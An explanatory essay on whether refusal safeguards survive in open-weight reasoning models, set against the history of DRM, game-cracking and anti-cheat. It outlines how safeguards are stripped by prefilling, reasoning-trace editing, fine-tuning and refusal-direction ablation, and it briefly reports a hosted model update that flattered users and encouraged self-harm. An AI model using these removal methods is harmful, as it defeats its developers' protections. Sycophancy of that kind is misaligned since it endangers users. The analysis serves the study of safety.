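# Can safeguards hold inside reasoning models that the attacker fully controls?

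## What the holder of an open-weight reasoning model controls

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies the term even when the developer keeps the training data and code private, which is why "open source" is usually the wrong name for such a release. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the download site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models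 have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average.

Developers train open-weight reasoning models to refuse certain requests. Whether that training can hold when the user owns the files, the machine and the software depends first on what the user can access.

### From weights to answer

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. The larger of OpenAI's two models has 116.8 billion weights, which take up 60.8 GiB on disk, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of, in this case, 201,088 entries. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. The software generates all of the model's text by drawing one of these entries, adding it to the end of the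 sequence and running the calculation again.

A conversation therefore has to be turned into one long sequence before the model can continue it. The chat template does this with special tokens that mark where each message starts and stops and who supplied it. The gpt-oss template labels each message as coming from the system, the developer or the user, and OpenAI trained the models to prioritize them in that order when instructions conflict. The template also divides the model's output into channels, one for reasoning and one for the answer the user sees.

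The text in the reasoning channel is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes it as generated token by token, exactly like the answer that follows. It has no protected status. Every token depends on all the tokens before it, so the answer depends on the trace. The marks that attribute a passage to the user or to the model are also just tokens in the sequence, so whoever assembles the sequence decides what appears as the model's own reasoning.

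### What the user sets

In symbols, the software draws the answer from

p(answer | prompt, trace, weights)

The vertical bar means "given". "Prompt" here means everything before the trace, including the template and any system message. Sampling settings, such as how strongly the software favours the most likely token, also matter but add little to the argument.

In ordinary use nobody picks the trace. The model writes it, so the trace is a random draw as well, and the chance of a given answer is an average over all the traces the model might have written:

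p(answer | prompt, weights) = Σ p(trace | prompt, weights) × p(answer | prompt, trace, weights)

where the sum runs over traces. Safety training can work on either factor. It can make the model likely to write a trace that ends in a decision to decline, and it can make the model likely to decline whatever the trace contains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes a declining trace 99 times in 100 and then always declines, but complies 95% of the time after the remaining trace. A user who can only send prompts gets compliance in just under 1% of attempts. A user who can supply the second kind of trace gets it in 95%. The weights are the same in both cases, and so is the prompt. The second user has simply thrown away the factor that did most of the protecting.

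Customers of a hosted service send text to a model on the company's computers, and the company controls the rest. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says that the service does not expose the raw reasoning and offers summaries or encrypted copies instead. Anthropic also returns its models' reasoning in encrypted form. When a customer sends a block of reasoning back as part of a longer conversation, a signature lets the service verify that the model generated it, as AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes. On the newest models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the block must also arrive with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. Otherwise the service returns an error or, if the customer has chosen this option, drops the block. Anthropic's stated purpose is to hinder distillation, the training of another model on its models' output, rather than to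 protect refusal. The mechanism still prevents customers from reading or altering the raw reasoning, but only because the key and the check are on machines they do not control.

Some hosted services let customers write the beginning of the model's answer, and some let them train a private copy of the model on their own examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several published demonstrations of safeguard removal used such training services. But the hosting company sees the requests and can withdraw the feature. Nobody has this oversight of a local user, who controls the prompt, the reasoning trace and the weights.

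### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Refusal is a trained tendency to decline certain requests. Developers add it late in training, after the model has learned most of what it knows. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment. The model first learns from examples to recall written safety policies and reason about them in its trace. A second model that is given the policies then scores its attempts, and training reinforces the better ones. This changes the weights so that the model is more likely to decline in some contexts. The file contains no list of forbidden topics and no switch for refusal.

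Refusal does work in the setting where developers usually test it. When OpenAI wrapped forbidden requests in known jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusal, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output in about 98 to 99% of cases across four categories of harm. These tests change only the prompt, so they don't measure how well refusal holds up when someone changes the reasoning trace or the weights.

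A filter is a separate program that reads what goes into the model or comes out of it and blocks what looks dangerous. A monitor watches for signs of misuse, sometimes by reading the trace. OpenAI deliberately put no direct training pressure on the content of gpt-oss's traces, partly so that businesses running the model could build such monitors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls these safeguards scaffolding-based, and contrasts them with model-based ones, which a user cannot easily separate from the model. The institute considers scaffolding-based safeguards worth releasing because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give other developers something to build on. They give no protection against a determined local user, who can simply run the model without them. He can also leave out any watermarks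 that the sampling software would add to the model's output.

Only safeguards built into the weights can therefore affect this user. Even these may not hold, because the user also controls the weights.

### Four ways to change the terms

Prefilling means placing text at the start of the model's output, which the model then continues as if it had written it. It has ordinary uses, such as forcing an answer into a fixed format. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a technical reference, documents it as a feature of some hosted models, while others return an error. There is no reason for local software to reject a prefill. A prefill fixes the opening of the reasoning trace or the answer, depending on which channel it is placed in, and the model supplies the rest. Prefilling doesn't change the weights or require more hardware than the model already does. The user only needs to be able to run the model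 and control the text that goes into it.

Trace editing gives the user more control over the same term. The user lets the model reason, then changes, cuts or replaces part of the trace and has the model continue from the altered version, most of which may still be the model's own text. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that outcomes varied much less between attempts when they held a trace fixed, which is evidence that this term affects refusal and does not merely accompany it. Trace editing takes about the same skill and hardware as prefilling, plus the patience to read what the model wrote.

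Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Most people who do it want a model that handles their language or trade better. It can also weaken refusal, and Tse and colleagues point to evidence that this sometimes happens by accident, when the examples are entirely harmless. Unlike methods that only manipulate text, fine-tuning requires a set of examples, some familiarity with training software, and more memory than running the model takes. A less demanding variant, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small number of added parameters instead of the full set. Tse and colleagues judge that a skilled developer with a single server can use LoRA, while full fine-tuning calls for a professional team.

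The last method changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to the next token. Researchers have found that in many chat models one direction in the space of these numbers, called the refusal direction, tracks whether the model will refuse. The user can suppress the component along this direction during each run or permanently by editing the weights. In the formula, both count as changes to the weights term because both alter the function that turns prompt and trace into an answer. Because public tools exist, the user needs some understanding of model internals but need not be a career researcher. The method also takes far less computation than training. On the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues examined, it raised compliance less reliably than on older chat models and did some damage to general ability.

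Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activations that weakens its safeguards. Fine-tuning and removing a refusal direction are both examples, and Casper and colleagues list others, including pruning parts of the network, merging two models and compressing the weights. Prefilling and trace editing are not tampering, and a defence against tampering may not help against them, or vice versa.

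### The attacker

The rest of the argument assumes an attacker who has the complete weights and runs them with software he chooses. He has read whatever the developer published about the safeguards, so his attacks are adaptive, meaning that he designs them with knowledge of the defence. He never contacts the developer. He wants a model that no longer refuses but can still reason. Only this last condition favours the defender, because a safeguard that could not be removed without destroying the model's general ability would still work against him.

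A developer has no contact with downloaded copies of its model, so it can't do most of what companies do when something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, because a downloaded copy changes only if its owner installs the patch.

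Hardware and motivation are both reasons to doubt that this attacker is realistic. OpenAI's larger model fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor and the smaller one runs in 16 GB of memory, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report for a Chinese technology site, puts that model's weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, and concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern.

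Both points are fair, but they would matter more if each user had to remove the safeguards alone. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools up to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's, and argue that what passes between tiers matters more than any single tier. A professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users can download it. Security engineers call this "break once, run everywhere", because one successful break can be copied to all users with almost no effort. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards are already in circulation. Access to such models therefore depends on the skill of the most capable person willing to share one, rather than the skill of the typical user, and, for the largest models, on the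 price of enough hardware to run the copy.

### Refusing, being able, and the distance between

Arguments about open-weight safety often conflate whether a model refuses a task, whether it could do the task if it tried, and what resources it takes to turn a model that refuses into one that does the task. Capability here means what a model can do when it tries, whether or not it normally agrees to. A high refusal rate doesn't measure capability, and a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge can understate it if the model declined to answer the questions rather than getting them wrong.

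Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the model's capabilities separately from its refusals. To simulate an adversary with technical skill, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and a large computing budget, it trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity, and measured its capabilities. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even this copy did not reach the company's threshold for "High" capability in either field. The case for release therefore rested on the model's limited capabilities, and much worse refusal scores would not have changed the advisers' conclusion.

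Tse and colleagues likewise recommend judging open-weight models in general by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights. They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, and cite evidence that it widens as models grow. A developer can narrow the gap by reducing what the model can do without safeguards. Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge the model already has. Neither method permanently limits the model's capability, because fine-tuning can teach new knowledge as well as unlock existing capabilities. The work of producing a dangerous model may therefore include teaching it the missing knowledge.

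Tamper resistance measures how much effort it takes to make a safeguard fail while keeping the model useful. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that practical defences can at best make the work onerous. If they are right, tamper resistance is always a matter of degree. When an experiment breaks a safeguard with a certain amount of effort, it shows that the minimum effort needed is no higher than that. The minimum could be lower, because an easier attack may exist that nobody has tried. Establishing how low it could be requires a certificate, which is a proved lower bound on the effort that a stated class of attacks needs.

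## What happened to copy protection and DRM

Film studios, record companies and game publishers were shipping protected files to machines they did not control long before anyone released an open-weight model. Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that limits what buyers can do with a digital work, for example by preventing them from copying a film or running a game on more than one computer. It has been used for more than 25 years, always on machines that the attacker owned.

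Ordinary encryption keeps a message from an outsider who lacks the key. DRM has to let a customer watch a film while preventing that same customer from copying it. A publisher can encrypt the disc, but the player has to decrypt it to show the film, so the key and the decrypted film both end up on the customer's machine. Designers can hide the key, split it up or change it often, but they still have to supply it.

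Even a perfectly hidden key can't stop viewers from recording the picture on the screen. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, reported that a video-capture card costing about $100 was enough to record and share programmes from a subscription television service.

### CSS and the SDMI challenge

The Content Scramble System (CSS) protected films on DVD, which went on sale in Japan in late 1996 and in the United States in 1997. Each disc held an encrypted film and several hundred encrypted copies of the key needed to play it. Every manufacturer had its own player key, which decrypted one of those copies. If a manufacturer's key leaked, the licensing body could in principle leave that manufacturer's copy off future discs.

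In October 1999 a small group that included a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, published DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The group had found a poorly hidden player key in a piece of playback software. CSS, the DVD encryption system, used a weak cipher with keys only 40 bits long, and within weeks cryptographers showed how to recover the other player keys. Withdrawing the leaked key would therefore have achieved nothing. The licensing body could not replace the cipher, because the millions of players already in people's homes worked only with CSS.

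Biddle and colleagues point out that CSS, the DVD encryption scheme, was broken very soon after storage, compression and bandwidth improved enough for people to share films online. Until then, few people had much use for a decrypted film. They also note that code for breaking it spread across websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools. The studios kept selling discs after they lost control of copying, and Biddle and colleagues count the DVD as a huge commercial success.

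The music industry tried watermarks, which are faint signals in a recording that devices can detect but listeners can't hear. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of record labels, electronics makers and technology firms, wanted music players to check for the signal and block unauthorised copies. In September 2000 it invited the public to attack its candidate technologies, including four watermarks. Contestants had about three weeks and could win up to $10,000 for removing a mark without spoiling the sound.

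A team led by Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, reported that it had defeated all four watermarks. SDMI had supplied a few music clips and an online service that judged each attempt, but no player to take apart, so the team had much less to work with than a real pirate would have had. The team gave up its claim to the prize, which would have required it to keep its methods secret. In April 2001 it withdrew a paper on the results after the recording industry's trade association sent a letter warning of legal action. SDMI suspended its activities in May without adopting any of the watermarks, and the team presented its work in August.

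Biddle and colleagues doubted that watermarks would work even if the law required every device to check for them. Most schemes put the same secret key in every detector, and somebody would extract it. On a personal computer, the user could replace the detection software. A device that refuses some files is also worth less to its buyer than one that plays them all.

### Why one copy is enough

Biddle and colleagues used "darknet" to mean all the ways in which people share digital works without permission, including file-sharing networks, copied discs and emailed passwords. Their argument rests on the assumptions that some fraction of users will always be able to get a widely distributed work into a form they can copy, that users will copy works that interest them if they can, and that fast connections link these users to one another.

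If all three are true, protection has to hold against every customer, including the most expert. Suppose that N people own a work and that each of them, independently, breaks the protection with probability p. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten million people own a copy and each has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the protection (both numbers are invented), the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.995%. Cutting each owner's chance tenfold lowers this only to 63%. The formula also understates the risk because it treats attackers as a random sample of customers. In practice, the few people with the right skills choose to attack, and they keep trying. Once one of them succeeds, everyone else only has to download the cracked copy.

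Biddle and colleagues call a system weak if it is open to "break-once, break everywhere" attacks, in which what someone learns by breaking one player works on all the others. CSS was weak in this sense. A stronger system gives each player different secrets, so an attacker has to start again with each one. This stops the method from spreading, but it doesn't stop a leaked film from spreading, because the decrypted copy plays on any machine without any secrets. "Break once, run everywhere" can therefore apply to the method, the decrypted copy or both.

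The argument covers only works that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, not military or industrial secrets. It also depends on how well the darknet functions. Even sophisticated DRM would be useless if copies instantly reached everyone who wanted them, but a system as weak as CSS would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups. By the time the paper appeared, legal action had shut down central music servers and Napster, the first popular file-sharing service. On the decentralised networks that followed, a tiny share of users supplied most of the files and had no real anonymity, which made them good targets for lawsuits. The engineers expected sharing to survive this legal pressure by moving into overlapping circles of friends.

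"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" also warned publishers that stronger protection can drive away paying customers, because a song in a DRM wrapper costs money and does less than the pirated version. It advised sellers competing with the darknet to offer convenience and low prices, and said they would probably earn more by selling unprotected files. The major record labels eventually agreed, and by 2009 all of them were letting Apple sell their music without DRM.

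### Sony BMG's discs and the revocable keys of AACS

Before the record labels gave up on copy protection, Sony BMG tried to add it to music CDs, a format that had none. CD players can't decrypt anything, so the music on the discs it sold in 2005 had to be unencrypted, and any machine that could read a disc could read the music. The protection was a Windows program on the disc that installed itself when a customer put the disc into a computer, then interfered with copying. XCP, one of the two products that Sony BMG used, also hid itself with a rootkit, which is software that conceals files and processes from the computer's owner.

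On October 31, 2005, the Windows specialist Mark Russinovich reported finding the rootkit on his own computer. Within two weeks, malware writers were using it to hide their programs too. Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs in November, after customers had bought about two million. Its first tool for removing the software opened another security hole. Lawsuits followed, and Sony BMG settled with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2007.

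Sony BMG's program restrained only customers who let it run. Anyone who did not could copy the disc and share the result without defeating any encryption. Even to restrain the customers who ran it, Sony BMG had to work against them on their own computers, and doing so cost far more than the program could have saved.

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protected films on the high-definition formats HD DVD and Blu-ray, both launched in 2006, was a much better design. Its designers had learned from CSS and gave players individual sets of keys. Each disc carried a block of data from which any approved player could calculate the film's key. If attackers extracted a player's keys, the licensing body could change the block on future discs so that those keys no longer worked.

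The first public decryption program appeared in December 2006. Users of an online forum found keys to individual films in the memory of computers running playback software, and in February 2007 one of them published a key that worked on every disc then on sale in either format. In April the licensing body revoked the keys of the affected software players and told users to update them. The first discs with new keys came out in late May, about a week after a commercial copying program became able to handle them. The licensing body also sent legal demands to websites that displayed the old key. Huge numbers of people responded by reposting it, and the news site Digg gave up trying to delete it.

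Revocation stopped the compromised players from opening new discs, as intended. But it could not protect films already on sale, and it held off attackers only until they extracted the next key.

### Denuvo

Denuvo Anti-Tamper is the strongest recent case for DRM. Publishers including Electronic Arts, Ubisoft, Capcom and Sony use it to protect PC games. When a player first starts a protected game, Denuvo's servers authorise it for that computer, which the software identifies by its hardware. The game keeps checking that it is still on the same computer. Parts of it run inside a virtual machine, a simulated processor whose instructions are hard for an outsider to interpret.

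To produce a true crack, an attacker has to find these checks in the game's code and remove or disable them. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes how the contest went:

| Period | How long the protection held |
|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month before the first break |
| From 2016 | About a year and a half of near immunity |
| 2017 | Release-day cracks common again |
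| 2018 | Weeks or months per game, after Denuvo added a further layer of obfuscation |
| 2019 | Crackers caught up again |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games never cracked, and the rest long after release |
| Early 2026 | Hours for several major games |

*Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (Schneier, 2017) described Denuvo as a failure at an earlier low point. The company then regained its lead over crackers, which CSS never could. A publisher can put a new version of Denuvo into its next game without replacing any hardware, and crackers have to attack each game separately. Between 2020 and 2025, apparently only two crackers were working on Denuvo, first one calling herself Empress and then one known as voices38. Denuvo's success in those years therefore depended partly on how few people had the skill and patience to attack it, and a new method that needed less of either could quickly end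 that success.

That method arrived in December 2025, when a collective called MKDev demonstrated it on the game *Persona 5 Royal* and published an explanation. It uses a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and can control what hardware information the system receives. Denuvo's checks stay in the game and run correctly, but the hypervisor intercepts their queries and returns false information that passes them. The method is therefore a bypass rather than a crack. According to TechSpot, it is also much simpler to make than a crack, which remains long and complex work for a modern game.

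Other groups took up the idea, especially one called DenuvOwO. Tom's Hardware reports that a pirated version of *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared about an hour after release, and one of *Crimson Desert* on its launch day. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reports that *Pragmata*'s protection was broken two days before the game's official release. In April 2026, users on piracy forums announced that every single-player Denuvo game had been broken, except virtual-reality titles. Many of the newly broken games had gone uncracked for years.

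At first, players who used the bypass had to switch off several of Windows's main security features and install a stranger's software at a level where antivirus programs can barely detect it. Some people who repackage pirated games for easy download initially refused to carry these releases, and their makers urged players to turn the security features back on after playing. Later versions required fewer changes.

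### What Irdeto tried

At the end of March 2026, Irdeto said it was preparing updated versions for the affected games, and promised that they would not slow the games down or run any deeper in the operating system. The second promise limited its options, because a hypervisor sits below the level at which Denuvo runs. HotHardware suggests that Denuvo could still look for signs of an unfamiliar hypervisor, such as odd timing, though this could cause problems for paying players. Early results were modest. TechSpot mentions a *Mega Man* collection that seemed somewhat harder to break and held for a few days instead of a few hours.

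A second measure moved part of the protection off the customer's machine. In April the publisher 2K Games and Denuvo reportedly added a recurring online check to *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. According to Video Games Chronicle's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM*, the game's authorisation expires after 14 days, and after that the game will not start until it gets a new one from Denuvo's servers.

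Sources disagree about whether the online check stops the bypass. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* says that the bypass can't imitate the check, because the reply has to come from a server, although a full crack could remove the code that asks for it. Notebookcheck says that the check will have no effect on the bypass because a virtualisation layer can trick the DRM. The first account is more convincing, since Notebookcheck's reason only explains how the local checks fail. If it is right, the improvement comes from a computer that Denuvo controls, much as hosted AI services protect their models' reasoning with keys that stay on the company's side. The check also affects paying players, whose games stop working if they spend too long offline or if the servers close.

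In August DenuvOwO was still updating its bypasses, including one for the newly released "Enhanced" version of *Crimson Desert*, according to PlayGround.ru's *DenuvOwO обновили гипервизор-взломы для Crimson Desert Enhanced*. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports that voices38 began releasing true cracks faster over the summer and released five in a single day in early September. These cracks remove the checks altogether and avoid the bypass's main drawback because they leave Windows's security features alone.

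On September 14 Denuvo sued voices38 in a US federal court over 26 games. It did not own the copyright in any of them, so it relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Van der Sar explains that this law bans breaking the locks that publishers put on copyrighted works, or giving others the means to do so, and that anyone harmed as a result can sue. The law thus gives DRM a second defence that doesn't depend on the lock's strength. It had helped film studios win an injunction against a magazine that published DeCSS, and it was the basis of the warning that Felten's team received, but it didn't make the knowledge secret again in either case.

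The lawsuit reportedly led DenuvOwO, a group it did not name, to disband within two weeks. By then the group had bypassed the protection on more than 60 games. *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) relays a forum user's guess that all of the group's releases include the source code of the bypass, which would let others continue the work without much trouble. It also reports that another group, RUNE, can now defeat Denuvo combined with VMProtect, a tool that obscures a program's code.

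Finding the defendant has been harder. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that by late November 2026, Discord had returned a record of a deleted account with no contact details, and Reddit had refused to hand over anything. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, had supplied data on seven accounts whose billing and login records pointed to countries from Germany to Kazakhstan. Denuvo asked the court for another 90 days. Meanwhile, voices38 had released more cracks, most recently of *Phantom Blade Zero*.

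A default judgment could still make it easier to get download links removed, and the lawsuit may deter other crackers. But after eight months of new versions, online checks and legal action, it was not clear that Denuvo could again hold off cracks for the weeks or months it once sold.

### What delay was worth

Denuvo's customers were paying for temporary protection. PC games earn much of their money soon after release, so a publisher can profit even if the protection is later broken. The best evidence of how much publishers gain is *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, a study by William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, published in *Entertainment Computing*. He studied 86 games that used Denuvo and came out on Steam from September 2014 through 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12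 weeks after release*. Because publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, he estimated revenue from the number of user reviews and players.

Publishers tend to protect the games they expect to sell well, so comparing games with and without DRM would be misleading. Every game in Volckmann's sample had Denuvo, but the games differed in whether and when somebody cracked it. TweakTown quotes his description of the method: "I exploit the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". If the timing of a crack has little to do with how a game's sales would otherwise have developed, the revenue of games that are still uncracked indicates what the cracked games would have earned had they stayed uncracked.

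Volckmann estimated that a crack in the first week cost a publisher about 20% of revenue, while one after six weeks cost about 5%, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. Slashdot gives the overall average loss as 19%, but heise online's *Games* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first 12 weeks. After 12 weeks a crack made practically no difference, because there was little revenue left to lose. Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove Denuvo at minimal cost, and might even gain sales from players who dislike DRM.

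By these estimates, a game that would earn $100 million if nobody cracked it would lose $20 million to a crack in the first week and $5 million to a crack after six weeks. Delaying the crack by those weeks would therefore be worth about $15 million to the publisher, before subtracting Denuvo's fees and any sales lost to people who won't buy a game that uses it. The study can't measure those lost sales because it includes no games without Denuvo.

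The main weakness in the design is that crackers choose their targets. If they first cracked heavily advertised games whose sales would have dropped quickly anyway, some of that drop would look like an effect of piracy. Reviews and player counts are also imperfect measures of revenue, particularly when a publisher cuts its prices. Still, the estimates fit publishers' behavior. Several have removed Denuvo from games such as *Monster Hunter World* and *Resident Evil Village* some time after release, and Tom's Hardware mentions reports that publishers pay for it by the month or by the activation.

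The sample predates the hypervisor bypass. If the same figures apply to games that are bypassed on launch day, publishers are losing close to the full 20% and paying for Denuvo as well. The loss may be somewhat smaller, because some players who would use an ordinary crack won't turn off their computer's defences for a game.

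## Anti-cheat, consoles and secure hardware

Some protections on customers' own machines have held much longer than Denuvo's. Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013, and nobody publicly broke its startup code until 2026. A few online games have made cheating expensive and unreliable, though none has kept out every cheater. Console and game makers had advantages that film studios lacked, chiefly servers that players don't control and chips holding secrets that the device's owner can't read.

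### How anti-cheat works

In online shooting games, the most popular cheats are wallhacks, which show opponents through walls, and aimbots, which aim the player's gun. Both depend on information the game keeps in the memory of the player's own computer. Security researchers call this a man-at-the-end attack, because the attacker owns the device the defender wants to protect. The University of Birmingham paper *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* notes that, unlike with an ordinary virus, the end user "will help the attack succeed rather than try to prevent it".

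*A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) divides the defences into checks in the game's own software, drivers in the operating system's kernel, trusted hardware and detection on the server. The least intrusive checks run as an ordinary program beside the game. They compare the game's files with known fingerprints, look for suspicious programs and try to stop analysis tools from attaching to the game. A cheat can hide from these checks if it runs with more privileges than they do.

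Many games therefore install a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can inspect everything else on the computer. Windows normally loads only drivers with an approved signature, which anti-cheat companies can get and cheat makers can't, so the defender starts with more power than the attacker. Cheat makers have responded by exploiting flaws in other companies' signed drivers, and anti-cheat companies now block the drivers they know to be flawed. A driver that loads with the game can also miss changes a cheat made earlier. Vanguard, which protects Riot Games's *Valorant*, avoids this by loading when the computer starts and running even when nobody is playing.

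*If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (2024) warns that such software differs little from a rootkit, and that a rogue version could devastate the computers it runs on. Vanguard met strong objections when Riot introduced it. But it also makes cheating harder for a user's opponents, which gave users a reason to accept it that Sony BMG's customers never had.

Even a driver that loads early can't detect everything that happened before Windows started. Hardware attestation addresses this with a security chip that vouches for the software that started. Each program in the start-up sequence takes a fingerprint of the next one before running it, and the chip mixes that fingerprint into a running total:

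new total = hash(old total, fingerprint of the next program)

A hash is a calculation that turns any data into a short number and is practically impossible to reverse. The final total depends on which programs started and in what order, and software can't simply set it to a chosen value. The chip signs the total with a key that never leaves it, and the game company's server checks whether the total is one it accepts. A related feature, Secure Boot, blocks start-up software that lacks an approved signature. By the end of 2025, *Battlefield 6* and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* required Secure Boot and a security chip on PCs.

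Attestation shows which software started, but not whether someone has plugged in a device to read the computer's memory. Modern PCs have a defence against such devices, but in December 2025 Riot disclosed that some motherboards from four large manufacturers indicated that it was on when it had not started properly. Riot told affected players to update their firmware.

All these checks run on hardware that the player owns, but a game can make its decisions on a server instead. In a game with server-side authority, the player's computer sends only inputs, such as a movement or a shot, and the server calculates what happens. A cheater who changes the amount of ammunition in his computer's memory changes only the number on his own screen.

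The server can't do everything, because the player's computer needs an opponent's position to draw him. To avoid delays, the server often sends this position slightly before the opponent comes into view, and a wallhack can display it. Aimbots are even harder for the server to stop, because their inputs can look like a skilled player's. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) note in *Anti-Cheat* that crude aimbots have largely given way to ones that imitate natural aiming. Server-side authority therefore protects information that stays on the server and decisions made there.

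### What stronger anti-cheat achieves

Collins, a security researcher at the University of Birmingham, and his colleagues also measured whether stronger checks on the player's machine make a difference. In late 2023, they ran 14 tests on 11 popular shooting games rather than buying cheats. Most of the tests imitated one building block of a cheat, and the researchers recorded whether the game blocked the attempt, crashed or banned the account.

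*Valorant* came first in the resulting ranking and *Fortnite* second. *Battlefield 1*, which checks almost nothing on the player's machine, came last. Kernel access helped but did not guarantee strong protection. The driver that protects *Call of Duty: Warzone* detected none of the kernel-level tests, while *Overwatch 2*, which has no driver, came sixth and punished even minor offences with bans.

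The researchers then collected prices from 21 websites that sell cheats by subscription, and averaged them for each game. The correlation between the strength of a game's anti-cheat and the price of cheats for it was 0.948, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The number of players had almost no relation to the price. For 37 days the team also tracked the status pages of nine sites, which show whether each cheat is working. The stronger the anti-cheat, the less often cheats worked, with a correlation of −0.765. On average, cheats were available 98% of the time for *Battlefield 1*, 86% for *Counter-Strike 2*, 70% for *Fortnite* and 50% for *Valorant*.

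None of this kept cheats off the market. The sites sold them for all 11 games, at about $10 to $240 a month. Every game except *Rainbow Six Siege* had at least one monitored cheat that stayed available throughout the 37 days. Collins and colleagues estimated from the web traffic of 80 sites and typical conversion rates for online shops that the sellers had 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and took in $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year.

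Eleven games are a small sample, but a correlation of 0.948 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The measured checks may not have caused the high prices, though, because the tests left out server-side detection and scans for known cheats, and a company that invests in one kind of defence probably invests in the others. The uptime figures come from sellers, who have a reason to exaggerate them. Most plausibly, strong anti-cheat makes cheating cost more and work less often, but doesn't prevent it.

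Online game companies can ban a cheater's account and computer, which they recognise by the serial numbers of its parts. These bans make it more expensive even to study the system, because a cheat developer risks an account, and perhaps a machine, with each failed experiment. Someone trying to crack a film's copy protection can fail repeatedly in private without that risk.

Companies can also update the game for everyone at once, because players can't connect without the update. When *The Finals* received a small update during the study, half of the monitored cheats went offline within a day. A larger update a few days later took five offline for two to seven days. A cheat can be copied as easily as a film, but a popular cheat is also easier for the anti-cheat company to obtain and recognise.

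The attackers in this study are weaker than a computer's owner could be, because cheat sellers want a product that customers can install on an unaltered copy of Windows and so leave the operating system's own protections in place. Courts have also put some pressure on sellers. Bungie, the developer of *Destiny 2*, won $6.7 million in damages from one cheat seller, and most of the sites it sued stopped offering cheats for that game, but all of them stayed in business and sold cheats for other games.

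### Consoles

A console maker designs the whole machine, so it can put keys in a custom chip and allow only software it has signed. Engineers call the checks at startup a chain of trust. A small program permanently fixed in the chip at the factory checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after that, and so on up to the game.

Consoles also limit the damage from a leaked copy. Unlike a decrypted film, a copied console game normally runs only on a console whose owner has broken its protection, or on an emulator if one exists. The maker can tolerate a few expert attackers as long as most customers can't or won't modify their consoles.

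The Xbox One has the best security record of any recent console. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes a separate security processor that starts before the rest of the system. The processor's permanent start-up program has only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, which Microsoft reviewed heavily. For this record, Pure Xbox (2026) credits the design that Tony Chen, a Microsoft security engineer, explained in a 2019 talk.

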